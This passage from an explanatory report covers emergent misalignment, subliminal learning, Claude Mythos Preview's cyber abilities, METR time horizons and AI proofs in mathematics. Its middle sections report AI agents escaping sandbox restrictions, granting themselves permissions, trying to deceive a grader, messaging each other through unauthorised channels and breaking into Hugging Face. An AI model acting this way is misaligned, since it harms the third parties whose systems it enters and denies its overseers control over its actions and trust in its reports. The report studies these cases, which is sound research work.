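Jose and Stastny also tried to give the permission in advance. Before the coding tasks, they trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then described cheating favourably, even when challenged. But after learning to cheat, it was more misaligned than models not trained on the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. Its stated views on cheating therefore poorly predicted what it would learn from cheating. They tested only one model and one set of tasks, and more extensive training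 might have worked.

### Cures that hide the effect

Later experiments suggest that training on harmless examples removes emergent misalignment less completely than it first seemed to. Wang and colleagues had found that just 200 such examples removed all sign of it.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a model on bad financial advice, then on good advice, then on bad advice again. About 40 good examples seemed to undo the misalignment caused by the bad advice and even to prevent it from returning. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and further bad advice could misalign the model again.

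A cure can also remove the effect only from the questions researchers usually ask. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the same eight questions with and without an instruction to write the answer as a Python text string.

| Model | Share of insecure code in training | Harmful answers, usual questions | Harmful answers, Python format |
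|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |

A developer who tested GPT-4o with only the usual questions would have thought it almost unaffected, even when nine tenths of its training examples contained insecure code. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with poisonous ingredients and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave no harmful answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were harmful when the person was on a fishing trip.

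Dubiński and colleagues found the same weakness in other cures. Models trained on 10,000 harmless examples after the insecure code could pass the usual tests but still give harmful answers when a question contained hints of code. Models trained with inoculation prompting misbehaved when given instructions that resembled the original permission in form, even if they meant the opposite. The result with code for a class also needs correcting, because GPT-4.1 does become misaligned after that training, but shows it when a question mentions an educational purpose. Still, the cures often lowered the rate of harmful answers even when such hints were present.

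*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that a single rate of harmful answers depends on the judge, the cutoff and the questions, and can lead researchers to mistake a loss of ability for a change in conduct. Two models with similar rates may behave badly in quite different ways.

### Preferences carried by numbers

In all these experiments, a careful reader could at least have seen that something was wrong with the examples. Cloud and colleagues described a case in 2025 in which a reader would see nothing wrong. They called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

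1. Researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to love cats, and then ask it only to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers and the commas and spaces between them.
3. They fine-tune a second model, the student, on about 10,000 of the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student named cats more often than before, sometimes with a remark such as "Purrfect!" The transfer worked best when teacher and student were copies of the same model. Cloud and colleagues explained why with a mathematical argument, which a toy network can illustrate. Suppose the network has two parameters, a and b, both starting at zero. Its score for a certain number is a + 2b, and its score for "cat" is 2a + b.

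Training the teacher to prefer cats raises a to 0.2 and b to 0.1. Its score for "cat", 2a + b, becomes 0.5, and as a side effect its score for the number, a + 2b, becomes 0.4. The student starts with both parameters at zero and trains only until its score for the number is 0.4. Training changes each parameter in proportion to its effect on that score, so a rises to 0.08 and b to 0.16. The student's score for "cat" is then 2 × 0.08 + 0.16 = 0.32, although no example mentioned cats. In a network of different origin, the same parameters might affect the scores differently. If the score for "cat" were 2a − b, the same training would leave it at zero.

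Real networks do not follow this rule so strictly. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of small students from teachers related to them to varying degrees. They counted how many students became more likely than any student in a control group to name the teacher's animal.

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median rise among those, in percentage points |
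|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different design (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

A common origin therefore makes a very large difference but is not strictly necessary.

The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues didn't find it in Llama 3.1. In Qwen2.5, the student's preference for wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when training and test used the same standard opening instruction, but only to about 13% when the test omitted it. The effect vanished when they trained all the model's parameters, so they concluded that it comes from LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. But Tang and colleagues got the effect when they trained all the parameters of a different model, so LoRA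 can't be the only cause.

What the student learns can differ from what the teacher had. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that the number lists also make related preferences more likely. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), 65% of answers named crimson as the favourite colour when the teacher was told to love it, but only 9% named the owl as the favourite animal after the equivalent lesson. Students also came to represent unrelated pictures as closer to the teacher's subject, even when the teacher was told to hate it.

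Tang and colleagues found that part of the effect came from how often each number appeared. They made new lists by drawing numbers at random with the teacher's frequencies, which destroyed any pattern in their order. In the Pythia models, these lists still produced between 40% and 92% of the original effect. In the OLMo models, where the preference was for elephants, they produced between 5% and 36%. Someone who counted the numbers could therefore have noticed that the teacher's lists were unusual, but could not have known that they had anything to do with elephants.

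## Case reports: abilities and conduct that surprised a model's makers

In the fine-tuning experiments, researchers could easily trace causes because they had a second copy of the model for comparison. They rarely have one for the largest models, and developers keep most of the training secret. Outsiders therefore have to rely on case reports, in which someone noticed that a model could do, or had done, something its makers had not expected. To weigh such a report, readers need to know who was surprised and by what, how the ability or conduct was discovered, and whether anything in the training helped produce it.

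### GPT-3 and the skills people found later

Arithmetic was one unplanned skill that appeared in the largest version of GPT-3. Another was writing simple web pages from a description in English, which some users had the model doing soon after they got access to it in 2020.

Nobody had set out to teach GPT-3 arithmetic or programming, but the web text it was trained to predict contained a great deal of both. People were surprised by how much it had learned.

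Step-by-step prompting took much longer to find. Researchers described it in 2022, about two years after GPT-3 came out. Any list of a large model's abilities is therefore provisional, because it includes only those people have found so far.

How long testers let a model work also affects what they find. They usually set a budget of tokens, which limits how much text the model can process and write during a task. The UK's AI Security Institute and the company Irregular found that larger budgets rarely used to help in cybersecurity tests, because models soon got stuck. Since November 2025, the strongest models have been able to make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, and have solved some tasks for the first time as a result. Failing a test on an ordinary budget is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be that a model can't do the task, especially if an attacker could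 afford to spend more than the testers did.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and decided not to release it to the public. The model's *System Card* (2026) reports "a striking leap in cyber capabilities". The model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write working attacks that used them, without human help. Anthropic gave access only to partners that maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers found them.

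The model only partly surprised its makers. Early signs during training had suggested that it would be very capable in general, and for the first time Anthropic spent 24 hours checking a model's conduct before letting staff use it widely. That use began on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Anthropic noticed much of what the model had learned before anyone outside the company could use it.

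An exploit is a working attack built on a software flaw, and writing one is a different skill from finding the flaw. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that no public test of exploit writing was hard enough for Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it. Two harder tests appeared within weeks. ExploitGym asks a model to exploit 898 known flaws. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in one widely used piece of browser software and awards credit for each stage of an attack.

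AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on a simulated company network attack, which has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. The table compares Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous leading model.

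| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's simulated attack: average steps completed, out of 32 | 16 | 22 |
| AISI's simulated attack: complete attacks in 10 attempts | 0 | 3 |
| ExploitGym: flaws exploited as intended, out of 898 | 15 | 157 |
| ExploitBench: flaws exploited all the way to full control, out of 41 | 0 | 21 |

The first two rows come from the same attempts. A solid improvement of six more steps on average made the difference between never finishing the attack and sometimes finishing it. Similarly, every model could trigger the flaws on ExploitBench, and Opus 4.6 and later models could get some way beyond that. Part of the leap therefore comes from counting only complete successes.

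AISI's simulated network was also an easy target, with no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it access, but did not know whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed AISI's other simulation, an attack on industrial equipment, though it got stuck in the ordinary office network before reaching the equipment.

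In May, after that failure, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed both simulations. It completed the industrial one in 3 of 10 attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The newer version had the same name but better parameters, so even a careful list of the model's abilities went out of date within weeks.

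### Seven months early

A large improvement can still be roughly what people should have expected if earlier models were improving quickly. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) checked this for Mythos Preview by combining about fifteen sets of cybersecurity tests, mostly of exploit writing, into a single index. Scores had risen along a roughly straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, which would have reached the model's April score around November.

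The 90% interval for that lead is 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Although the intervals overlap, Epoch AI judged Mythos Preview much better at writing exploits. Some people had thought the two models were about equal. Epoch AI attributed this confusion to several early comparisons that used an older, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and to some tests on which both models were already close to the highest possible score.

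The evidence about finding flaws is less clear. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations recorded, and the count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws, so they were searching much harder than before. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them.

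There is some evidence that earlier models would also have found the flaws that Mythos Preview found. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had reportedly used several AI tools before they tried Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, was much more impressed and compared the model to elite human researchers, but saw no entirely new kinds of flaw. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. The main advantages of Mythos Preview seemed to be fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious, which save people a lot of time.

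AISI had also underestimated how soon models would become good at attacking software, a skill people had expected them to develop. It measures the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated this length was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than the earlier projections. AISI said it was unclear whether this was a new, faster trend.

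### Where the skill came from

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, a post published with the model, Anthropic said that it had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview to have these abilities and attributed them to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. T3 CIDERS (2026), a university cybersecurity project, gave its followers nearly the opposite account the same day, describing a model "honed to excel in cybersecurity red-team tasks".

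If Anthropic is right, this is a striking case of unanticipated learning, because any developer that makes its models better at programming may also make them better at breaking into computers, whether it wants to or not. But if Anthropic did train the model to break into computers, it gave the model this ability deliberately.

There are good reasons to suspect that Anthropic trained the model directly to attack software. Reinforcement learning suits this task very well, because anyone can download huge amounts of software to practise on, and checking whether an attack worked is far easier than devising one. Anthropic already trained its models on programming tasks in simulated computers, and it could have turned the cybersecurity exercises from its safety tests into training tasks. The scores also fit this explanation, with enormous gains in cybersecurity, large ones in programming and smaller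 ones in most other subjects. Models had made similar leaps in competition mathematics and programming the year before, after developers concentrated on those subjects.

This argument is speculation by people outside the company, and the same scores also fit Anthropic's account, because attacking software depends largely on programming skill. If direct training was the cause, Anthropic's statement was either untrue or true only in a narrow sense of "explicitly".

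The post *Is Mythos good at cyber because it kept hacking Anthropic* proposes that training rewarded the skill by accident. Anthropic had disclosed that during training the model sometimes got around restrictions and downloaded data from the internet that let it take a shortcut through its task. It succeeded in about 0.01% of attempts. That sounds negligible, but the post estimates from public information that training included hundreds of millions of attempts. If there were 200 million, then

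200,000,000 × 0.0001 = 20,000

attempts ended in a successful escape from the restrictions. The post estimates that in roughly 100,000 more the model gave itself permissions it was not supposed to have. Since these tricks helped it finish its tasks, training would usually have rewarded them.

The post's author was about 70% confident that this practice had made the model noticeably better at cybersecurity. Commenters objected that rewarding a model for breaking rules may make it more likely to break them without making it better at doing so, and that training environments may offer too few kinds of obstacle to teach much. One commenter thought there was nothing to explain, because any agent that programs well will be good at attacking badly protected software.

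A later model, Claude Opus 5, provides some evidence. Anthropic says, in a passage another commenter quotes, that it "intentionally avoided" training Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, a firmer statement than the one about Mythos Preview. Opus 5 still improved substantially. It came close to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, at finding flaws but remained well behind at exploiting them.

That result supports Anthropic's explanation for finding flaws, an ability that seems to come largely with general programming skill. Exploiting them apparently takes something more, perhaps deliberate practice, accidental practice or a more capable starting model. The comparison doesn't show which, because Opus 5 and Mythos 5 may differ in many other ways.

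### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software, and had switched off some safeguards so the results would show their full ability. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work in teams. A few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was available to the public in some version.

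OpenAI invited outside researchers to study what happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), conducted on behalf of the research organisation METR, examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found they could leave messages for one another in a shared software service, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 took part in the attack.

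#### What the agents did together

Many of the agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its flaws cannot be exploited in the required way. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and 93% of the tasks mentioned on the message board were among those 198.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the secret strings that counted as answers. But a published description of ExploitGym mentions a grader that also checks how a model got its answer, and the agents assumed in their reasoning that such a grader would disqualify them. They spent days trying to deceive it, although OpenAI's version had no such grader. Wijk and colleagues believe that the agents could have received full marks immediately by submitting the strings.

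They divided this work among themselves. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it. The agents developed conventions for claiming, pausing or vetoing a job, and some signed their messages so that others could verify the sender. Agents near the end of their budgets volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own attempts but give the others information, and one volunteer was told to go ahead if it accepted "permadeath".

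The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this project. Agents found login details that users had left exposed on the internet and used them to get deeper into the company's systems. OpenAI reports that the agents went from controlling a single process to having administrator access to several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

#### What seemed to move them

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. The model could give an agent several tags, and it tagged 97 as interested in the grader, 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. Wijk and colleagues concluded that learning about the grader mattered more than stealing answers, whereas OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions online. The tags are consistent with both accounts. Many agents had no clear idea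 how the attack would help and hoped to find something useful.

The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and sometimes that it might be unethical, but this seldom changed what they did. One agent refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a real person and ask for access, although it had found login details that the attack relied on. A search of all the records found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

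The researchers found little sign that the agents were hostile to people or had any aim beyond doing well on the test and helping other agents do the same. Even the agents' attempts to falsify records were aimed at the grader they imagined. These findings call for some caution because the researchers had six days at OpenAI and far too much material to read. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, which made mistakes and tended to describe the agents' conduct charitably. They also had no access to the main model.

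### Who was surprised

OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face while it was happening, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out. But some of its staff had seen parts of the same behaviour weeks earlier. OpenAI's own chronology includes these events:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a file |
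| About 26 May | An internal team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet against the rules |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to an improvised message board, and they advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' traffic takes the shared service down, and staff find that someone has gained an administrator's control of it |
| 7 July | After repairs, OpenAI resumes the tests |
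| 8 July | Agents find a new way to leave messages |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in by an unknown attacker |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the break-in with its own agents |

OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incidents did not grasp the importance of the message board in early July. Its staff had therefore noticed the behaviour long before the company understood it. This is closer to Wiener's fear than anything the checkers programs did, because the agents had finished before people understood what the agents were doing. But people had time to stop them. Ten weeks passed between the first note and the discovery, and staff had at least three chances to look harder.

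### A new ability, or a new use of old ones

The agents' makers already knew models could do almost everything the agents did, or had trained them to do it. The test existed to measure skill at attacking software. OpenAI had trained the main model to persist with hard problems and to cooperate with other agents through an official tool. Cheating on tests is an old problem in reinforcement learning.

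The training had also rewarded some of the unwanted conduct. OpenAI reviewed records of the agents' reasoning during training and found that some had learned to pass messages through improvised channels. In another case, an agent had to set a particular time for a post on a website, but the site had no way to do this. The agent took control of the computer it was running on, changed the time and earned the reward. This kind of probing became more common over the course of one of the training runs behind the main model. Unauthorised communication stayed about as frequent overall, but serious cases rose sharply.

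OpenAI did not intend to teach any of this, just as the designers of the hide-and-seek game did not intend to let agents ride on boxes. Training produced the conduct, although nobody specified or wanted it. The evidence that it came from training is OpenAI's alone, because the company's agreement with Wijk and colleagues excluded the question of how the behaviour had arisen in training.

The scale of the cooperation does seem to have been new. Wijk and colleagues think the agents reached some milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability could not have reached alone. For example, an agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it cannot observe the grading, but it can leave something behind that reports on it to the others. Testing agents one at a time would not have revealed what hundreds of them could do together.

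The agents also learned as a group without any training. This was a test, so their parameters presumably stayed the same. The agents shared discoveries through messages, and hundreds could be using a discovery within hours. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material that the earlier ones had left behind and used it to regain administrator privileges inside OpenAI's own systems, which finally set off the alarm. Measuring how quickly a model learns during training would miss this kind of learning.

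How the agents would have behaved under other conditions is uncertain. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for its products. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the LessWrong post that presented METR's findings, blamed the test because it told agents to attack software and then gave many of them impossible tasks. Both points suggest that the circumstances mattered a great deal, but that is not very reassuring, since OpenAI created those circumstances without expecting the result.

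### How far to trust such cases

People write reports about the cases that surprise them, not about the thousands of agents that quietly fail their tasks, so published cases can show that a behavior is possible but not how often it happens. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wants developers to record them systematically.

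Anthropic tried to count such incidents after discovering one in its cybersecurity tests. It searched about 481 million records and found four in all, with no others as serious. The search also covered many other kinds of work, so four in 481 million is not the risk of running a cybersecurity test. All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, which had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access.

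Striking cases also tend to look less impressive when someone checks them. During the first weeks that Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview, several people said it had made a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic says, in a passage reproduced in *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, that it followed up each claim and found the contribution real, but smaller than or different from what people had first thought. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out a plan a person had given it. Anthropic checked only the positive claims, so it would have missed any contribution that people had underrated.

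The makers have a commercial interest in how these stories sound. Calling a model too dangerous to release advertises its abilities, and saying that it was not trained to have them makes it sound more impressive. After an accident, the company benefits instead from making the model sound less dangerous. OpenAI described the Hugging Face break-in as the result of "a rare and unexpected confluence of events" and stressed that its products have safeguards that the test lacked. These incentives do not by themselves make either company's account false. AISI's tests confirmed much of what Anthropic had said about its model's ability, but not what it had said about the ability's origin.

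Outside investigators depend on the same companies. OpenAI chose the dates that Wijk and colleagues could examine and could remove confidential information from their report. The researchers stood by their conclusions but acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators had affected some of their decisions about the text. A LessWrong commenter argued that nobody should call such an inquiry independent. Another pointed out that OpenAI had let the researchers come back twice when their first set of data proved too small.

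The most serious gap in the evidence concerns the training data. Anthropic says it trained Mythos Preview on a private mixture of public web text, other datasets and material written by other models, followed by "substantial post-training and fine-tuning". That training could have included many cybersecurity exercises or none. Nobody outside Anthropic can search the data, or train a second copy without the parts that might have taught the model to attack software, so Anthropic's own statement is the main evidence that the model learned to do this without being taught.

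## Records of progress: how fast general ability has grown, and its gaps

People write case reports when a model surprises them, so these reports can't show how fast models improve in general. Measuring that requires giving the same tests to successive models over years. METR, whose researchers investigated the Hugging Face break-in, keeps the best-known record of such tests.

### Ability measured in hours

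METR's measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) describes the tasks as chosen to capture skills needed for research or software engineering. The calculation has three steps:

1. Skilled people attempt the tasks. According to a review on the blog emptysqua.re, METR paid them extra for speed or success, and they failed if they gave up, answered wrongly or ran out of time after eight hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, it counts as two hours.
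2. The model attempts the same tasks, with no time limit and a generous limit on tokens.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the model's successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log₂(h/t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. With invented values of four hours for h and 0.6 for b, the curve gives:

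| Length of task for a person | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% |
| 1 hour | 77% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 23% |

A user who needs the model to succeed 80% of the time could give it only tasks that take a person up to 48 minutes. So a four-hour horizon doesn't mean that anyone can safely leave the model to work alone for four hours. The horizon measures how long a person would need for the task, and the model may take a different amount of time.

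The record covers a very wide range:

| Model | Year of release | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 50 minutes |
| o3 | 2025 | Nearly 2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | About 12 hours |

METR first reported that the time horizon had doubled roughly every seven months, but growth then accelerated. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, gives four months. Over a year, the horizon grows by a factor of 3.3 if it doubles every seven months and by a factor of 8 if it doubles every four.

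Even people who work with these figures have underestimated how fast they would grow. On 14 January 2026, when the record was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra predicted a record of 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours.

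That figure is very imprecise, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, had often estimated how long they take humans instead of measuring it, and had almost run out of tasks that the newest models failed. If a model passes nearly everything, the task length at which it would succeed half the time lies beyond the longest tasks, and METR can only guess at it by extrapolating the fitted curve.

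Much stronger models have since replaced Opus 4.6. If the record had kept doubling every four months, it would have reached about 57 hours by November, but this figure is an extrapolation. METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. According to Newsroom America, some abilities were still growing exponentially.

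### The slope is firmer than the number

Reanalyses of METR's data support the rate of growth more than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human task times, which METR had treated as exact. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between one person and another would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

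A consistent error in the task times doesn't change the doubling time, because it affects old and new models by the same factor. If every task really takes people 2.3 times as long as METR thought, a 5-hour horizon becomes 11.5 hours and a 12-hour horizon becomes 27.6, but the ratio between them stays the same. An error that grows with the length of the task would change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler suspects that the people who attempted the harder tasks may have been more skilled, but couldn't test for this without more data from METR. That would make long tasks look shorter than they are for an ordinary professional, and progress look slower than it is.

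Equal steps on the chart also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and those that take about 30. So a model that can do the 3-minute tasks is not far from doing the 30-minute ones, whereas going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a tenfold increase, takes much more improvement. Part of the earlier growth therefore required relatively little improvement, but growth since 2025 has required more, because the leading models were already past the 30-minute tasks.

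### One scale for many tests

The time horizon covers mostly software. To compare models more broadly, researchers use benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Epoch AI finds that these tend to become too easy within one to three years. Amin (2026) reports in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* that by March 2026 the top five models on a popular coding benchmark were within 1.3 percentage points of one another, although their scores on a science benchmark still spread over 9.1 points.

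The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the scores of models tested on more than one benchmark. For each benchmark, an S-shaped curve relates a model's index value to its expected score.

In an invented example, model A scores 70% and model B scores 90% on an old test. On a newer test, B scores 20% and model C scores 60%. If scores on both tests rise equally steeply with ability, converting each score s to ln(s/(1 − s)) puts B 1.35 units above A and C 1.79 units above B. C is then 3.14 units above A, although they never took the same test, and A's predicted score on the newer test is about 6%.

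A single score for general ability is misleading unless abilities rise together. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software benchmarks alone, Fable led 167 to 164. Astra's overall lead came from other areas, including a record 170 in mathematics. The scale fits people even less well than it fits models. Most people find abstract visual puzzles easy and do little better than chance on graduate science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern, so no single ranking of people and models holds for both tests.

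### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is the clearest case of models producing something that wasn't in their training data. A few years ago, people mocked language models for failing to multiply. In 2025, two models won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. In 2026, models began solving open problems in large numbers.

In August, an internal version of Astra solved ten major open mathematics problems using about $2,000 worth of tokens (thezvi, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). On 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 more. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) in *On mass-produced math*, the model had attempted 4,000 problems, so it made progress on 9% of them. It fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing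 on average, which they very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

The Riemann hypothesis was proved on 20 November. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) describes the four-page announcement by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who had worked with Claude. The formal proof, written in the language Lean, had 17 million lines.

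Three days later Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, also with Lean versions, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in a November post, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The problem dates from the late 1970s and concerns two quantities that look almost the same. For a two-by-two table of numbers with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row,

determinant = ad − bc

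permanent = ad + bc

For a 20-by-20 table, the formulas for the determinant and the permanent, written out in full, are each a sum of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products. A shortcut computes the determinant in only thousands of steps. The new proofs show that no method using only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent while keeping the number of steps below a fixed power of the table's size.

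On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, on the invariant subspace problem. An operator is a rule that moves the points of a space while keeping straight lines straight and the origin fixed. If coordinates may be complex numbers, every operator on a space with a finite number of dimensions, at least two, maps some smaller space, such as a line, into itself. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether this also holds for every well-behaved operator on the standard infinite-dimensional space. Claude built an operator for which it doesn't, the blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* reported in December.

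*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 were resolved in six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the best single year had four.

### Did the models only recombine what they were given?

The results of 2026 refute the sceptics' long-standing claim that language models only recombine their training data, if that claim means that models can return only what some text already contains. A model might find a forgotten solution to a little-known problem in an old journal, but it could not have copied a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody had published one.

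If it means that models combine known methods in new ways, it is true of some of these results but isn't much of a limitation. Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognised one of his own favourite tricks in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions deeply creative. He also repeated a common saying among mathematicians that each of them has only a few tricks and keeps reusing them.

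Other results seem to contain new ideas. Dana Moshkovitz had worked for years on the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best solution to many problems. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that she said OpenAI's October proof of it uses a completely new construction. Aaronson has no doubt that mathematicians could do many new things with the ideas in the 372 papers once they understood them. Finding counterexamples to other people's conjectures might need less insight, but these made up only 21% of OpenAI's October results. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results from the past decade.

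The claim that machines only recombine what they are given holds if "recombine" covers any new arrangement of permitted steps. But every formal proof is a recombination in that sense, including those written by people, so the claim does not distinguish machines from people. Samuel's claim that nothing comes out of a machine that was not put in had the same weakness.

People sometimes share the credit with the model. Epoch AI counts a problem as solved by AI only if AI unambiguously contributed the core ideas. It refused to count one solution because an author had said that nobody could sharply separate the human and AI reasoning. The same question applies to Alpöge's work with Claude. People can't have helped much with each problem in a run through 4,000 problems at about three hours apiece, though OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs.

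A model that fails on nine problems in ten is still very useful where a proof checker can reject the bad attempts, but most work has no such checker, so the failures matter too.

### Work without an answer key

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standard it would apply to an employee. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six recent models met that standard on any task. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but Astra averaged 65% on these tasks, 17 points below Fable.

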